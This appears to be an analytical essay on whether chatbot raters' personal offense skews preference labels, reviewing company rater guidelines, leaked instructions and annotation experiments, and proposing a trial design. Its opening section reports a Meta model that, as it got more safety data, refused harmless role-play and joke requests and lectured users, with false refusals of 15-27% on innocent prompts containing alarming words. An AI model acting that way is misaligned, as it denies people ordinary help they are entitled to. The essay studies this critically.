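| 0% | Insulting jokes | Not given | Not given |
| 1% | Insulting jokes and a brief warning | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | A joke about age and a longer warning | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | A refusal, a lecture and some gentle jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | A refusal and a lecture | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | A refusal and a lecture | 0.93 | 0.38 |

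In its caption, Meta describes the change as the model learning not to produce offensive or problematic content. The model also became worse at giving the user what they wanted, so its helpfulness score fell. Its safety score rose most sharply when it began to refuse.

A second prompt asked the model to play a woman who has strong opinions about pizza and considers pineapple on it an abomination, then invited her out for a slice. When trained on half of the safety data, the model accepted and complained happily about toppings. When trained on all of it, the model declined, called the subject inappropriate for a professional setting and objected to the word "abomination", which the user had used to describe the character. The helpfulness score fell from 0.81 to 0.04. The safety score rose from 0.44 to 0.70, although the first reply was a harmless joke.

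These are selected examples, but Meta also measured false refusals more widely. They were much more common on innocent prompts that contained alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. The rate on those prompts ranged from 15% to 27% and increased with the share of safety data. On ordinary prompts it never exceeded 0.05%.

Meta varied the amount of safety data and not the wording of its instructions, so these results can't show that its harmlessness-first rule caused the lectures. Another likely source of the lectures was a part of the safety training in which Meta put an instruction in front of the user's prompt, collected the model's answer, and then trained the model to answer that way without the instruction. In one such instruction, Meta told the model that, when in doubt, "it's better to point out what is problematic with the human's question". Meta wrote this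 for the model and not for raters, but it encourages the same habit that a rule against lecturing would penalize.

### Explicit set-aside clauses

Google's search rater guidelines predate these chatbots, and more than 10,000 people work from them, according to Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search*. The edition of September 11, 2025, titled *General Guidelines* (2025), tells raters not to base ratings on their "personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs, or political views". This is a true set-aside clause. It doesn't mention offense by name, but it covers a rater who objects to pornography on religious grounds. Raters must instead follow the written instructions and represent the cultural standards of the place they rate for. In Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019), the equivalent section was headed "Raters Must Represent the User". People in that place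 may themselves find a good deal offensive, so the rater replaces her own reaction with her estimate of theirs. Sexually explicit results are appropriate only if the search clearly asks for them and has no other reasonable interpretation, and raters follow separate instructions for searches with clear, possible and no pornographic intent. Google described the September 2025 edition as a minor update that left its rating guidance unchanged, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025).

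Google's instructions to its search raters show that a large developer can tell thousands of people, in one sentence, to set aside personal offense. Google uses their ratings to measure and improve its search engine, so the instructions are not evidence of what it tells the people who rate its chatbots.

OpenAI released guidelines for ChatGPT's reviewers with its post of February 16, 2023. The post begins with complaints from users who had shared answers they considered politically biased, offensive or otherwise objectionable. Such complaints give a company reason to keep its reviewers' politics and tastes out of the ratings, but also to make reviewers more cautious about offensive material. The post's discussion of these complaints is therefore not evidence that the guidelines tell reviewers to set aside personal offense.

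Academic researchers have given more direct instructions. For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, the researchers told annotators to judge by Facebook's written standards "regardless of their personal opinion". They did not tell annotators that the posts came from Facebook or had been removed. Ten annotators judged each of 448 posts against the standards. The researchers separately collected ten judgments per post on whether the annotator personally thought it should be removed, so they still had a record of personal opinion.

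Other data sets released in 2025 came with the opposite instruction. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a collection of preference labels from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its instructions, under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", told participants to rely only on their own opinion, based on their "own thoughts and feelings". A participant who picked one draft because the other disgusted her would have done the task correctly, since the researchers wanted to record how preferences differ between people.

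*Hotter and Colder* (2025), a data set of Icelandic blog comments, takes a similar approach to labeling sentiment, emotion and bias. The researchers stressed to annotators how much their own judgment mattered and told them that no answer was strictly right or wrong. However, they also asked annotators to disregard the commenter's name and judge only the comment. Guidelines can therefore invite annotators to use their own feelings and still tell them to ignore a distraction.

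### Choosing and checking the raters

Developers can also influence how much distaste affects ratings by choosing who does the rating. Ouyang and colleagues screened the InstructGPT contractors for their ability to notice sensitive content, which they defined as anything that could "elicit strong negative feelings", including sexual, violent, judgmental and political text. Candidates flagged sensitive examples, and the researchers compared the flags with their own. For both this test and a ranking test, they used a soft cutoff of about 75% agreement. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

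A good rater needs to be able to notice that a scene could upset people without marking it down for that. The screening may still have favored people who are easily upset, since they would find upsetting text easier to spot. The ranking test would have caught some of those who let being upset affect their choices, provided the researchers' own rankings weren't affected in the same way.

Google warned LaMDA's workers that the chatbot had no active safety filters and might say inappropriate things, and it let anyone who was uncomfortable end the session. Letting people leave protects them from material they don't want to see, but it may also leave raters who mind such material less than the public does. Their labels would then reflect less distaste, even if nobody told them to set it aside.

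The project that built *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, combined both methods. It began collecting preference labels in September 2024. Every annotator first rated and ranked 100 examples that experts had already labeled. The team discussed mistakes and difficult cases with the annotators, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough could continue. The team also took special care in assigning potentially harmful or polarizing prompts, so that nobody came across distressing material unexpectedly.

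A test of this kind can have some of the same effect as a clause telling raters to set aside personal offense. If the experts had chosen the bloody version of a crime story in one of the examples, an annotator who kept choosing the clean version out of distaste would lose marks and learn why. But the test would train other annotators to act on the same distaste if the experts shared it.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open set of preference labels, checks annotators' choices by requiring written reasons. Annotators score each answer on five scales, rank the answers by strength of preference, and then justify the ranking in their own words, typically 10 to 50. They may not copy the explanation from a chatbot. If a rater explained her choice by calling the other answer "too gory", the company could find that label and decide whether to keep it. This works only if the rater knows her real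 reason and is willing to write it down.

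## What do leaked instructions tell contractors?

Journalists have also obtained rater instructions that companies meant to keep private, most of them newer than those in the developers' research papers. The passages they quote mostly describe a good answer or expand what a chatbot may write. None plainly instructs raters to set aside personal offense, as Google's search guidelines do, and under one set of instructions, contractors who rate images edited by Microsoft's Copilot are supposed to give their gut reaction.

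### The user's intent comes first

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media describes a project in which hundreds of contractors help OpenAI improve ChatGPT's replies. He saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and real users' prompts. The contractors read a prompt, summarize what they think the user is asking for, and rate and critique several replies. Cox paraphrases these steps but quotes one guide on the goal, which is a reply that understands "the user's intent" and gives accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

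Writing the summary first could limit the effect of a contractor's distaste. If she has just written that the user wants a grim crime story full of swearing, she can see that draft B doesn't match her summary. Like a content allowance, this step directs her attention back to the prompt. She may still decide that the cleaner draft has the more appropriate warmth, because the quoted standard doesn't specify how warm a story about a violent debt collector should be.

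Contractors sometimes also see an overview of the user's earlier requests to ChatGPT, which gives them context that the InstructGPT contractors lacked. If the overview mentioned three earlier chapters of a crime novel, a rater would have less reason to suspect the request. OpenAI says it filters out personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes.

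Under one guide, contractors escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns" or personal information. A contractor who thinks a request is dangerous can therefore report it instead of letting her worry affect the rating. This keeps distaste out of the ratings only if she can tell distaste from danger, and the quoted phrase is broad enough that a squeamish contractor could also escalate a crime story.

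The contractors work to improve ChatGPT's replies, partly by making it less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as a person. Cox distinguishes this work from the reviews OpenAI conducts when it detects users planning to hurt others. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

### Gut reactions to Copilot's images

Two weeks later, Cox's *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts — And They're Horrified* (2026) described contractors who judge photo edits by Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Cox obtained instruction guides, real prompts and pictures, and conversations from the contractors' internal message board. Contractors see a user's photo and request with two edited versions, and pick the better one. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), a summary of Cox's report, paraphrases the four criteria: whether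 the edit follows the instructions, whether it preserves the parts that should stay the same, whether it has visible artifacts, and its overall quality.

The four criteria don't mention taste, but they also don't tell a contractor to ignore it. She could count her disgust under "overall quality", which a set-aside clause would forbid. The criteria don't mention harm either, so a contractor who follows them should choose the more successful version of an edit even if she thinks Copilot should never have made it.

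Contractors described users asking Copilot to shorten a woman's skirt, enlarge her breasts or put people in sexual positions. Some saw pro-anorexia content, and one wrote, "I recoiled." Another found it hard to take the work seriously when asked to judge which model had "generated the appropriate bust size".

These reactions involve more than distaste. One worker called many of the prompts "dubiously consensual", and a woman has grounds for complaint when a stranger sexualizes her photo, even if no rater is offended. According to Bot Mutiny, a contractor who found a set of eight upskirt photos asked superiors to add an unsafe-content flag to the task. A contractor also quoted guidelines from Prolific, one of the companies that hire these workers. Prolific advises particular caution with disturbing or explicit content from generative AI because researchers can't fully control what participants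 see.

The instructions that Cox quotes directly tell contractors to rely on feeling. They should glance at the two edits and ask which "immediately feels like the better edit", and "when in doubt go with your first impression". The stated reason is that people notice subtle differences in quality that they find hard to describe. This is a sensible way to find out which of two edited faces looks slightly wrong, but a first impression of a sexualized photo combines the quality of the edit with the viewer's reaction to the subject. Written reasons, which HelpSteer3-Preference required, would be less useful here because the rater may not be able to explain what she noticed. Combining fixed criteria with gut feeling also mixes prescriptive and descriptive annotation, which Röttger and colleagues warned against.

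Disgust at a request doesn't always change which edit a contractor chooses, however. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the choice depends only on the gap between the two edits' scores, so disgust that lowers both scores equally has no effect. In an invented example, a contractor would choose an edit that fully carries out the request over a timid one 80% of the time, a gap of +1.39. If disgust takes 2 points off both edits, she still chooses the full edit 80% of the time. If it takes 2 points off the full edit but only 0.5 off the timid one, the gap falls to −0.11, and she chooses the full edit about 47% of the time. Disgust therefore distorts the labels most when one edit follows the user's instructions more closely than the other, which is one of the things contractors are supposed to measure.

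### Rules that let chatbots say more

The leaked document that comes closest to an instruction to set aside personal offense is from Surge AI, which hires contractors to train other companies' chatbots. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes the 83-page document, "Updated Safety Guidance", which Surge had left open to anyone with the link. Surge took it down after the magazine contacted it. Futurism also covered the document but relied on Inc.'s account, so its article doesn't independently confirm the wording.

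Inc. quotes the introduction, in which Surge told contractors that most of its changes let chatbots "do MORE than we allowed them to do before". A contractor who marked an answer unsafe when she personally thought it was fine might be "misreading the rules or overthinking it".

This advice corrects only cautious raters who personally think the answer is fine. Suppose a contractor has no objection to the violence in draft A but marks it unsafe because she thinks the rules require it. Surge's advice would make her reconsider. It wouldn't apply to a colleague who finds the violence revolting, because she doesn't personally think the answer is fine. In the quoted passage, Surge treated a rater's tolerance as a clue to what the rules mean, but didn't tell raters to discount their disgust. If tolerant contractors became more permissive while squeamish ones stayed the same, the two groups would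 disagree more often.

The examples in Surge's document give contractors more help. A chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people all wanting to push an agenda, but it can tell a good joke about gay people if the joke isn't insulting and doesn't put them at risk of harm. It should refuse to explain how to break into an office building, but if asked how people break into office buildings, it can answer in general terms and mention avoiding security and looking for unsecured entrances. A contractor who rejected every answer on an uncomfortable topic would get one case in each pair wrong. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher who studies digital labor, told Inc. that annotators must judge whether a prompt comes from curiosity or dangerous intent, and that the boundary of what is acceptable is murky.

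Surge required contractors to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety", even if they found those claims frightening. For that topic, the rule has much the same effect as an instruction to set aside personal offense, but it fixes the label in advance, so contractors don't have to notice and discount their feelings.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the story, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the document had more than 200 pages and defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behavior when building and training its AI products. The standards prohibited hate speech, with an exception that let the chatbot "create statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics."

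Meta's exception is an unusual content allowance because it permits a kind of statement that a harm criterion may well forbid. A contractor applying it might have to accept an insulting joke about gay people that a contractor applying Surge's rule would reject, even if the two found the joke equally offensive.

Business Insider reported on another Meta document, which covers how contractors train the company's chatbot to handle child sexual exploitation. According to Fox News, the guidelines set out what Meta permits and forbids. Contractors therefore can't reject every answer that touches on the subject, although almost everyone understandably finds it upsetting.

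A company can also ask for a different kind of bias. PolitiFact reports that programmers under Elon Musk worked to eliminate "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" from the replies of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. That aim for the model doesn't establish what xAI told its raters. If xAI did pass it on to them, a rater who marked an answer down as "woke" would be applying the company's political preferences rather than setting aside her own.

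### How much a leaked document proves

A leaked document can show that an instruction existed, and Surge and Meta both acknowledged theirs when reporters asked. But reporters quoted only a few sentences from documents of 83 or 200 pages, so a clause telling raters to set aside personal offense could appear on a page that no reporter quoted.

The scale and scope of the work can also be unclear. Digital Trends' *Copilot photo uploads can reach human reviewers, and faces reportedly aren’t blurred* notes that 404 Media's investigation doesn't establish how often users' uploads reach reviewers or which types of account are affected. Microsoft's privacy FAQ for an older version of Copilot had disclosed that people review some conversations, but it doesn't apply to the updated version available since August 18, 2026. Mynavi News' *Copilotのプロンプトや画像、人間の委託作業員がレビュー* (2026) says it is unclear whether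 that review and the image rating are the same process. The advice to trust a gut reaction is therefore weak evidence of what Microsoft tells people who rate Copilot's written answers.

Leaked instructions may also be out of date. Surge last updated its document on July 16, 2024, a year before Inc. reported on it. The company told Inc. that the document was several years old and only for internal research. The date of the last update seems to conflict with the document's stated age, although Surge may have written most of it earlier. If the document was only for research, contractors may never have used it to label answers for a client such as OpenAI or Google. Meta said it had removed the examples involving children, which it called erroneous, but hadn't revised other passages that Reuters had flagged. It declined to provide the updated document.

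Google reversed one of its instructions to Gemini raters in December 2024, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. The report was based on internal guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Contractors had previously been told to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or math. Google then told them not to skip such tasks. A journalist who had seen only the earlier guidelines would have reported the opposite of the new rule. The change concerned expertise, so it doesn't show whether contractors could skip a story that disgusted them.

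Even when an instruction is current, contractors may ignore it. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox quotes a contractor for various AI companies who chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. If one rater in ten always reversed their real preference, the faithful crime story's 80% share would fall to 74%. The company couldn't tell from the labels alone whether sabotage or distaste had caused the drop.

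Cox also obtained instructions for contractors who check other contractors' work for OpenAI, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. The checkers look for signs that a contractor has used AI, such as repetitive words and very fast work. The instructions tell them to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. A contractor who always chose the milder draft but wrote her own comments at a normal speed would show neither of these signs.

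Companies can also fail to enforce their own rules. A Meta spokesman acknowledged to Horwitz, the reporter on the Reuters story, that the company had inconsistently enforced its ban on sexualized chatbot conversations with minors.

Time pressure can make it even harder for raters to follow an instruction about their own feelings. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites Bloomberg's 2023 report that people rating Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer. Google told them they didn't need to do a "rigorous fact check". With so little time, a rater might not notice that disgust had influenced her choice, even if the guideline told her to set it aside.

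## Does telling annotators to disregard their feelings change their labels?

A rater can agree with an instruction to set aside her feelings and still mark down a story that disgusted her. To find out whether the instruction works, researchers have to give different instructions to comparable groups of annotators and compare the labels. Röttger and colleagues came close to doing this in a small experiment on hate speech. Annotators told to disregard their personal feelings agreed with each other far more than annotators in the other two groups did. But only the first group also received detailed guidelines, so the results don't show how much the instruction contributed.

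### Three groups label the same tweets

The researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly divided them into three groups of ten men and ten women. All three groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, in the same order, and only their instructions differed.

The researchers asked the descriptive group for their own opinions, using the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group had to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The researchers asked this group for objective judgments, told them to "disregard any feelings you might have about whether you personally find it hateful", and linked to the detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but their prompt contained nothing about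 feelings and gave only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

| Group | Told to disregard own feelings? | Standard supplied | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | No | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Yes | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | No | Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The gap between the prescriptive and descriptive groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it probably overstates the effect the same instructions would have on ordinary material. The researchers deliberately picked posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one. They note elsewhere in the paper that annotators can agree very closely on clear cases even with minimal guidelines, so new instructions have little to improve there.

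### What a kappa of 0.78 measures

Average agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave a post the same label. Twenty annotators form 190 pairs. If 17 of them choose one label and three choose the other, 139 pairs match, or 73%. With a single dissenter, 171 pairs match, or 90%. The descriptive group's average agreement was therefore about the same as if three annotators had dissented on every post, and the prescriptive group's was higher than if one had.

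Raw agreement looks impressive whenever one label is much more common than the other. Two annotators who each picked "hateful" at random 20% of the time would still match on 68% of posts, mostly because both had said "not hateful". Fleiss' kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

P is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means that the annotators did no better than chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. Röttger and colleagues report P and kappa, and rearranging the formula gives the missing figure:

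Pe = (P − κ) / (1 − κ)

Expected chance agreement is (0.739 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.67, for the descriptive group, about 0.71 for the prescriptive group, and about 0.68 for the control group. The descriptive group beat chance by only 6.5 percentage points out of a possible 33, while the prescriptive group beat it by 22 out of a possible 29.

Chance agreement also contains information about the labels themselves. When there are only two labels, it depends on how often the annotators used each one:

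Pe = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, the share of the rarer label, gives about 21% in the descriptive group, 17% in the prescriptive group and 20% in the control group. If the same label was rarer in all three groups, the overall split moved by only 3 or 4 points while kappa almost quadrupled. The published averages don't show which label was rarer, because chance agreement is the same whether 20% or 80% of the labels are "hateful". The individual labels, which the researchers released, would show this.

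Agreement can rise a great deal without any change in the overall share of "hateful" labels. Suppose 20 annotators label 200 posts, and 20% of their labels are "hateful". If a different set of four annotators applies that label to each post, kappa is slightly below zero. If all 20 apply it to the same 40 posts, kappa is 1. Similarly, the prescriptive instructions appear to have led annotators to apply the label to the same posts rather than to apply it less often.

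A company that wants to keep distaste out of its labels needs raters to stop marking down answers that are offensive but harmless. That is a shift in one direction, and it can leave a measure of agreement almost unchanged. In the earlier invented example of the crime story, a clause raised the share of raters choosing the faithful draft from 48% to 64%, enough to reverse the reward model's preference, but agreement between pairs of raters would rise only from 50% to 54%. Kappa could equally well rise because raters had all settled on the sanitized draft. The experiment on tweets therefore shows that instructions can make labels much more consistent, but not that they remove the effect of disgust.

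### Was it the clause or the guidelines?

Röttger and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the guidelines, because annotators in the control group agreed with each other as little as those in the descriptive group, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts caused disagreement. They infer that annotators with little instruction fall back on their own views, and that comprehensive guidelines are needed for high agreement.

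The first inference is reasonable. The second is less secure because the control group lacked both the clause and the guidelines. Its low kappa could be due entirely to the missing guidelines or partly to the missing clause. Separating the two effects would have required two more groups, one with the clause and a short definition and one with the guidelines but no clause. The prompts also differed in smaller ways. Only the prescriptive group was told that the researchers wanted objective judgments, and it had to click a link to see its guidelines, while the control group had the definition on screen.

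There is still a good argument that the clause could not have produced a kappa of 0.78 by itself. An annotator who ignores her feelings has to decide on some other basis whether a joke about a religion attacks its believers, and two calm people can disagree about that. Guidelines can settle the question. The clause may have helped indirectly, by persuading annotators to follow the guidelines when their first reaction suggested a different label. In that case, neither the clause nor the guidelines would work as well alone, and it would be a mistake to credit only one of them.

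A simulation provides some evidence on guidelines that don't explicitly tell annotators to disregard their feelings. Heineking (2024), in *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, prompted the language model Flan-T5 to label 10,000 passages of fan fiction for emotional, physical and sexual abuse. The model answered as ten people with different demographic profiles. Under two of the prompts, it had to imagine that the person had experienced abuse and decide whether the passage needed a warning. The prescriptive prompt left out the imagined experience and asked whether the passage contained acts or consequences of abuse. For emotional abuse, it listed examples such as intimidation, gaslighting and social isolation.

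No prompt mentioned disregarding feelings, but the ten simulated annotators agreed much more under the prescriptive prompt. Average kappa rose by between 3.4 and 5.8 standard deviations, depending on the type of abuse and the prompt used for comparison. This fits the view that concrete criteria are enough without such an instruction. The effect sizes are very large partly because one model played every annotator, so the 45 pairs probably varied much less than pairs of real people would. The simulation also can't test whether a person who feels disgust can set it aside. Heineking lists a check with human annotators as future work and cites earlier research in which this kind of prompting did not consistently reproduce human labels.

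More detailed guidelines don't always produce more agreement. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes a team that found more agreement among annotators on whether comments were toxic when the guideline was more generic. This may be because a broad category is easier to agree on than a narrow one, or because some detailed criteria still depend on the annotator's opinion. Röttger and colleagues describe an older data set whose annotators had 11 fine-grained criteria for hate speech, one of which was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag. Annotators have to decide for themselves which hashtags are problematic, just as they have to decide what counts as "gratuitous" under Google's rules for LaMDA.

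### What a definition does without a clause

A much larger project tested a short definition by itself. For the data set *D3CODE* (2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries each rated 40 social media comments on a five-point scale, from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. Half of them saw a note that defined extremely offensive language as profanity or strongly rude or vulgar language that uses fighting or hurtful words to insult a person or group. The other half relied on their own understanding of the term.

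This definition could reduce the effect of distaste. Under it, swearing that insults nobody isn't extremely offensive, so a participant who dislikes bad language in general would have a reason to lower some of her ratings. *D3CODE* does not compare the ratings of the two halves, but anyone could do so with its public data.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) used the same ratings to test whether the definition reduced differences between participants from eight world regions. It measured those differences with an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The statistic was 18.95 among participants without the definition and 15.22 among those with it, about a fifth lower. The regional differences were statistically significant both with and without the definition.

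A lower F statistic doesn't show how far ratings moved or in which direction. It can fall because regional averages converge or because people within each region disagree more. The definition covered only the top of the scale, so a participant hesitating between the second and third points had no more guidance than before. Nobody asked participants to ignore their feelings, either. With those limits, the result fits the control group's low kappa in the experiment on tweets, since a sentence or two of definition leaves most of the judgment to the annotator.

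### A clause without a comparison group

For *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues collected tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter protests, and had five American annotators label each one as offensive or not. They gave annotators a short definition and told them to judge the Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter tweets "independently from your opinion but solely based on the abusive content". For the election tweets, they replaced "opinion" with "political orientation".

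Every annotator received the clause because the study was designed to examine disagreement, not to test instructions. Comparing the election tweets with the others would not show whether the wording affected the labels, since the topic changed too.

The clause also fit poorly with the question, "Would you find the content of the messages offensive?", which an annotator can hardly answer without consulting her own reaction. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to read the clause as a warning against political bias only. On that reading, a Trump supporter should not call a tweet offensive merely because it praises Biden, but she can still report that swearing offends her.

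These annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.36, calculated from the published counts. All five gave the same label to 4,535 of the 10,753 tweets. They split four to one on 3,156 and three to two on 3,062. The share of annotator pairs who agreed was 100%, 60% and 40% in these three groups, or about 71% overall. About 34% of all labels were "offensive", so chance agreement would be 55%.

That is higher than the 0.15 that Röttger and colleagues measured with a short definition and no clause, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the clause either. Leonardelli and colleagues used different tweets, and they discarded the work of anyone who matched expert labels less than 70% of the time, which should have raised agreement. But they also chose many tweets on which a set of automatic classifiers had disagreed, which made the task harder. The 0.78 from the group that had both a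 clause and detailed guidelines is a more useful comparison. With a clause and only a short definition, Leonardelli and colleagues' annotators agreed far less than that group, even after careless workers were filtered out. Differences in the tweets could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The researchers read the tweets that had split annotators three to two and found several causes of disagreement that no instruction about feelings could fix. Some tweets referred to earlier messages that the annotators couldn't see. Others expressed general anger with no clear target, or asked rhetorical questions. The researchers also suspected that opinions about the protests and the election had influenced some annotators, even though the instructions had told them to leave those opinions out.

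They took the idea for the clause from a 2019 experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues on racial bias in hate speech labels. In that study and a later one, Sap's team found that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In the 2019 experiment, the team also tried prompts that drew attention to a tweet's dialect. According to Röttger and colleagues, such targeted prompts reduced the bias but did not definitively eliminate it.

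This is encouraging for anyone who wants to influence annotators through instructions, but a prompt about dialect works differently from a set-aside clause because it gives the annotator a fact about the text. If she learns that a word she took for an insult is ordinary in the writer's dialect, she may no longer find the tweet offensive, so she has no reaction to suppress. Some of OpenAI's contractors see an overview of a user's earlier requests, which can help in the same way. A set-aside clause is harder to follow, because a rater who dislikes the crime story still dislikes it and has to choose as if she didn't.

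### The screen can move labels as much as the wording

Labels can also change when the instructions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a labeling task. Everyone read a tutorial with the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and could reopen the definitions at any time. Each person labeled up to 50 tweets from the same set of 3,000. The versions differed only in how they presented the two labeling questions.

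| Version of the task | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

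The share of hate speech labels varied by 6.7 percentage points and the share of offensive language labels by 7.4. Beck and colleagues found a similar gap from question order alone in an earlier experiment, which Kern's team summarizes. Annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

The differences carried over into models. Kern and colleagues trained a separate text classifier on the labels from each version, then compared the classifiers' predictions for the same tweets. Agreement between pairs of classifiers, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. The classifiers trained on the single-screen labels differed most from the others on offensive language. These figures don't apply directly to reward models, which learn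 from comparisons instead of single labels, but they show that the design of the annotation screen can affect the trained model.

The arrangement of questions may also change labels, which makes it harder to tell what an instruction to set aside personal offense does. If a company added the instruction and also moved the harm question to its own screen, a 5-point change in the labels could easily come from the new screen. Even if a clean experiment showed that the instruction alone had a 5-point effect, designers may cause one at least as large without noticing when they arrange the questions.

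Kern and colleagues suggest why annotators are so easy to influence. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" something or "allow" it, and that such effects are stronger for opinion questions than for factual ones. People also save effort by settling for an answer that seems good enough. Asking whether a response meets a written criterion is closer to a factual question than asking whether it is offensive. Prescriptive instructions might therefore make raters less sensitive to the layout as well as more consistent with one another, although none of these experiments tested that.

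### A trial that would isolate the clause

These experiments all used posts or passages that annotators judged one at a time. A test for chatbot raters should use chatbot answers, and it should vary the clause and the guidelines separately. That takes four groups:

| | Short definition of harm | Detailed guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Set-aside clause | Group 3 | Group 4 |

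Comparing the two groups in the left column would show how the clause affects labels when raters have little other guidance. The same comparison in the right column would show whether the clause adds anything once raters have a full standard. If the clause changed labels only in the right column, that would support the idea that it works by getting raters to use the guidelines.

All four groups should answer the same question on the same screen, since layout alone can shift labels by several points. The clause should be a fixed sentence, such as "Do not mark an answer as harmful because you personally find it unpleasant." The groups without it could read a neutral sentence of similar length, in case any extra sentence slows people down. Each rater should take part in only one group, because someone who has read the clause can't label as if she hadn't.

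The choice of answers matters as much as the instructions. The set should include harmless answers that are likely to offend, like the bloody draft of the crime story, and dangerous but polite ones, such as a reply that recommends a toxic dose of a common medicine. A successful clause would reduce "harmful" labels on the first kind and leave them unchanged on the second. If "harmful" labels fell equally on both, the clause would only have made raters more lenient, and a company that adopted it would be training its chatbot to give worse medical advice. A measure of agreement such as kappa could miss this, because raters can agree with each other when they are all too lenient.

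Researchers should also count how many people leave each group early. Röttger and colleagues warned annotators about offensive language and let them withdraw at any point, and a trial with gory stories would have to do the same. If the clause irritated squeamish raters and more of them quit, the remaining labels would reflect less squeamishness even though no rater had set their feelings aside.

### How many raters the trial needs

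Suppose that raters without the clause mark 30% of the offensive but harmless answers as "harmful", and that the clause reduces this to 20%. These figures are assumptions. By convention, researchers plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent ratings needed in each group is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

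The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.20, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

But ratings from the same person aren't independent. A rater who marks one violent story as harmful will probably mark the next one too, so her twentieth rating adds less information than her first. The usual correction multiplies the sample by a design effect:

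1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person. With 20 ratings per person and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. Each group needs about 1,400 ratings from 70 raters, for a total of 280 raters. That is feasible, given that Kern and colleagues recruited more than three times as many.

The assumed correlation may be too low. In the *D3CODE* ratings, Davani and colleagues found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance. They measured offensiveness on a five-point scale, and a yes-or-no question about harm could produce a different figure, but the finding is a reason to plan for a correlation of 0.4 as well. The table shows how the requirements change, with 20 ratings per person throughout.

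| What the trial should detect | Assumed correlation | Ratings per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fall from 30% to 20% | 0.2 | 1,400 | 70 |
| A fall from 30% to 20% | 0.4 | 2,500 | 125 |
| A fall from 30% to 25% | 0.2 | 6,000 | 300 |
| A fall from 30% to 20% with a short definition, but none with detailed guidelines | 0.2 | 2,600 | 130 |

The last row covers the question the experiment on tweets left open, whether the effect of the clause depends on the guidelines. It assumes that raters with detailed guidelines mark 20% of the answers as harmful with or without the clause. Answering this question takes nearly twice as many raters as detecting the clause's effect in one column, because the researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own margin of error. If the clause worked equally well in both columns, the researchers could pool the columns and would need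 only about 35 raters per group.

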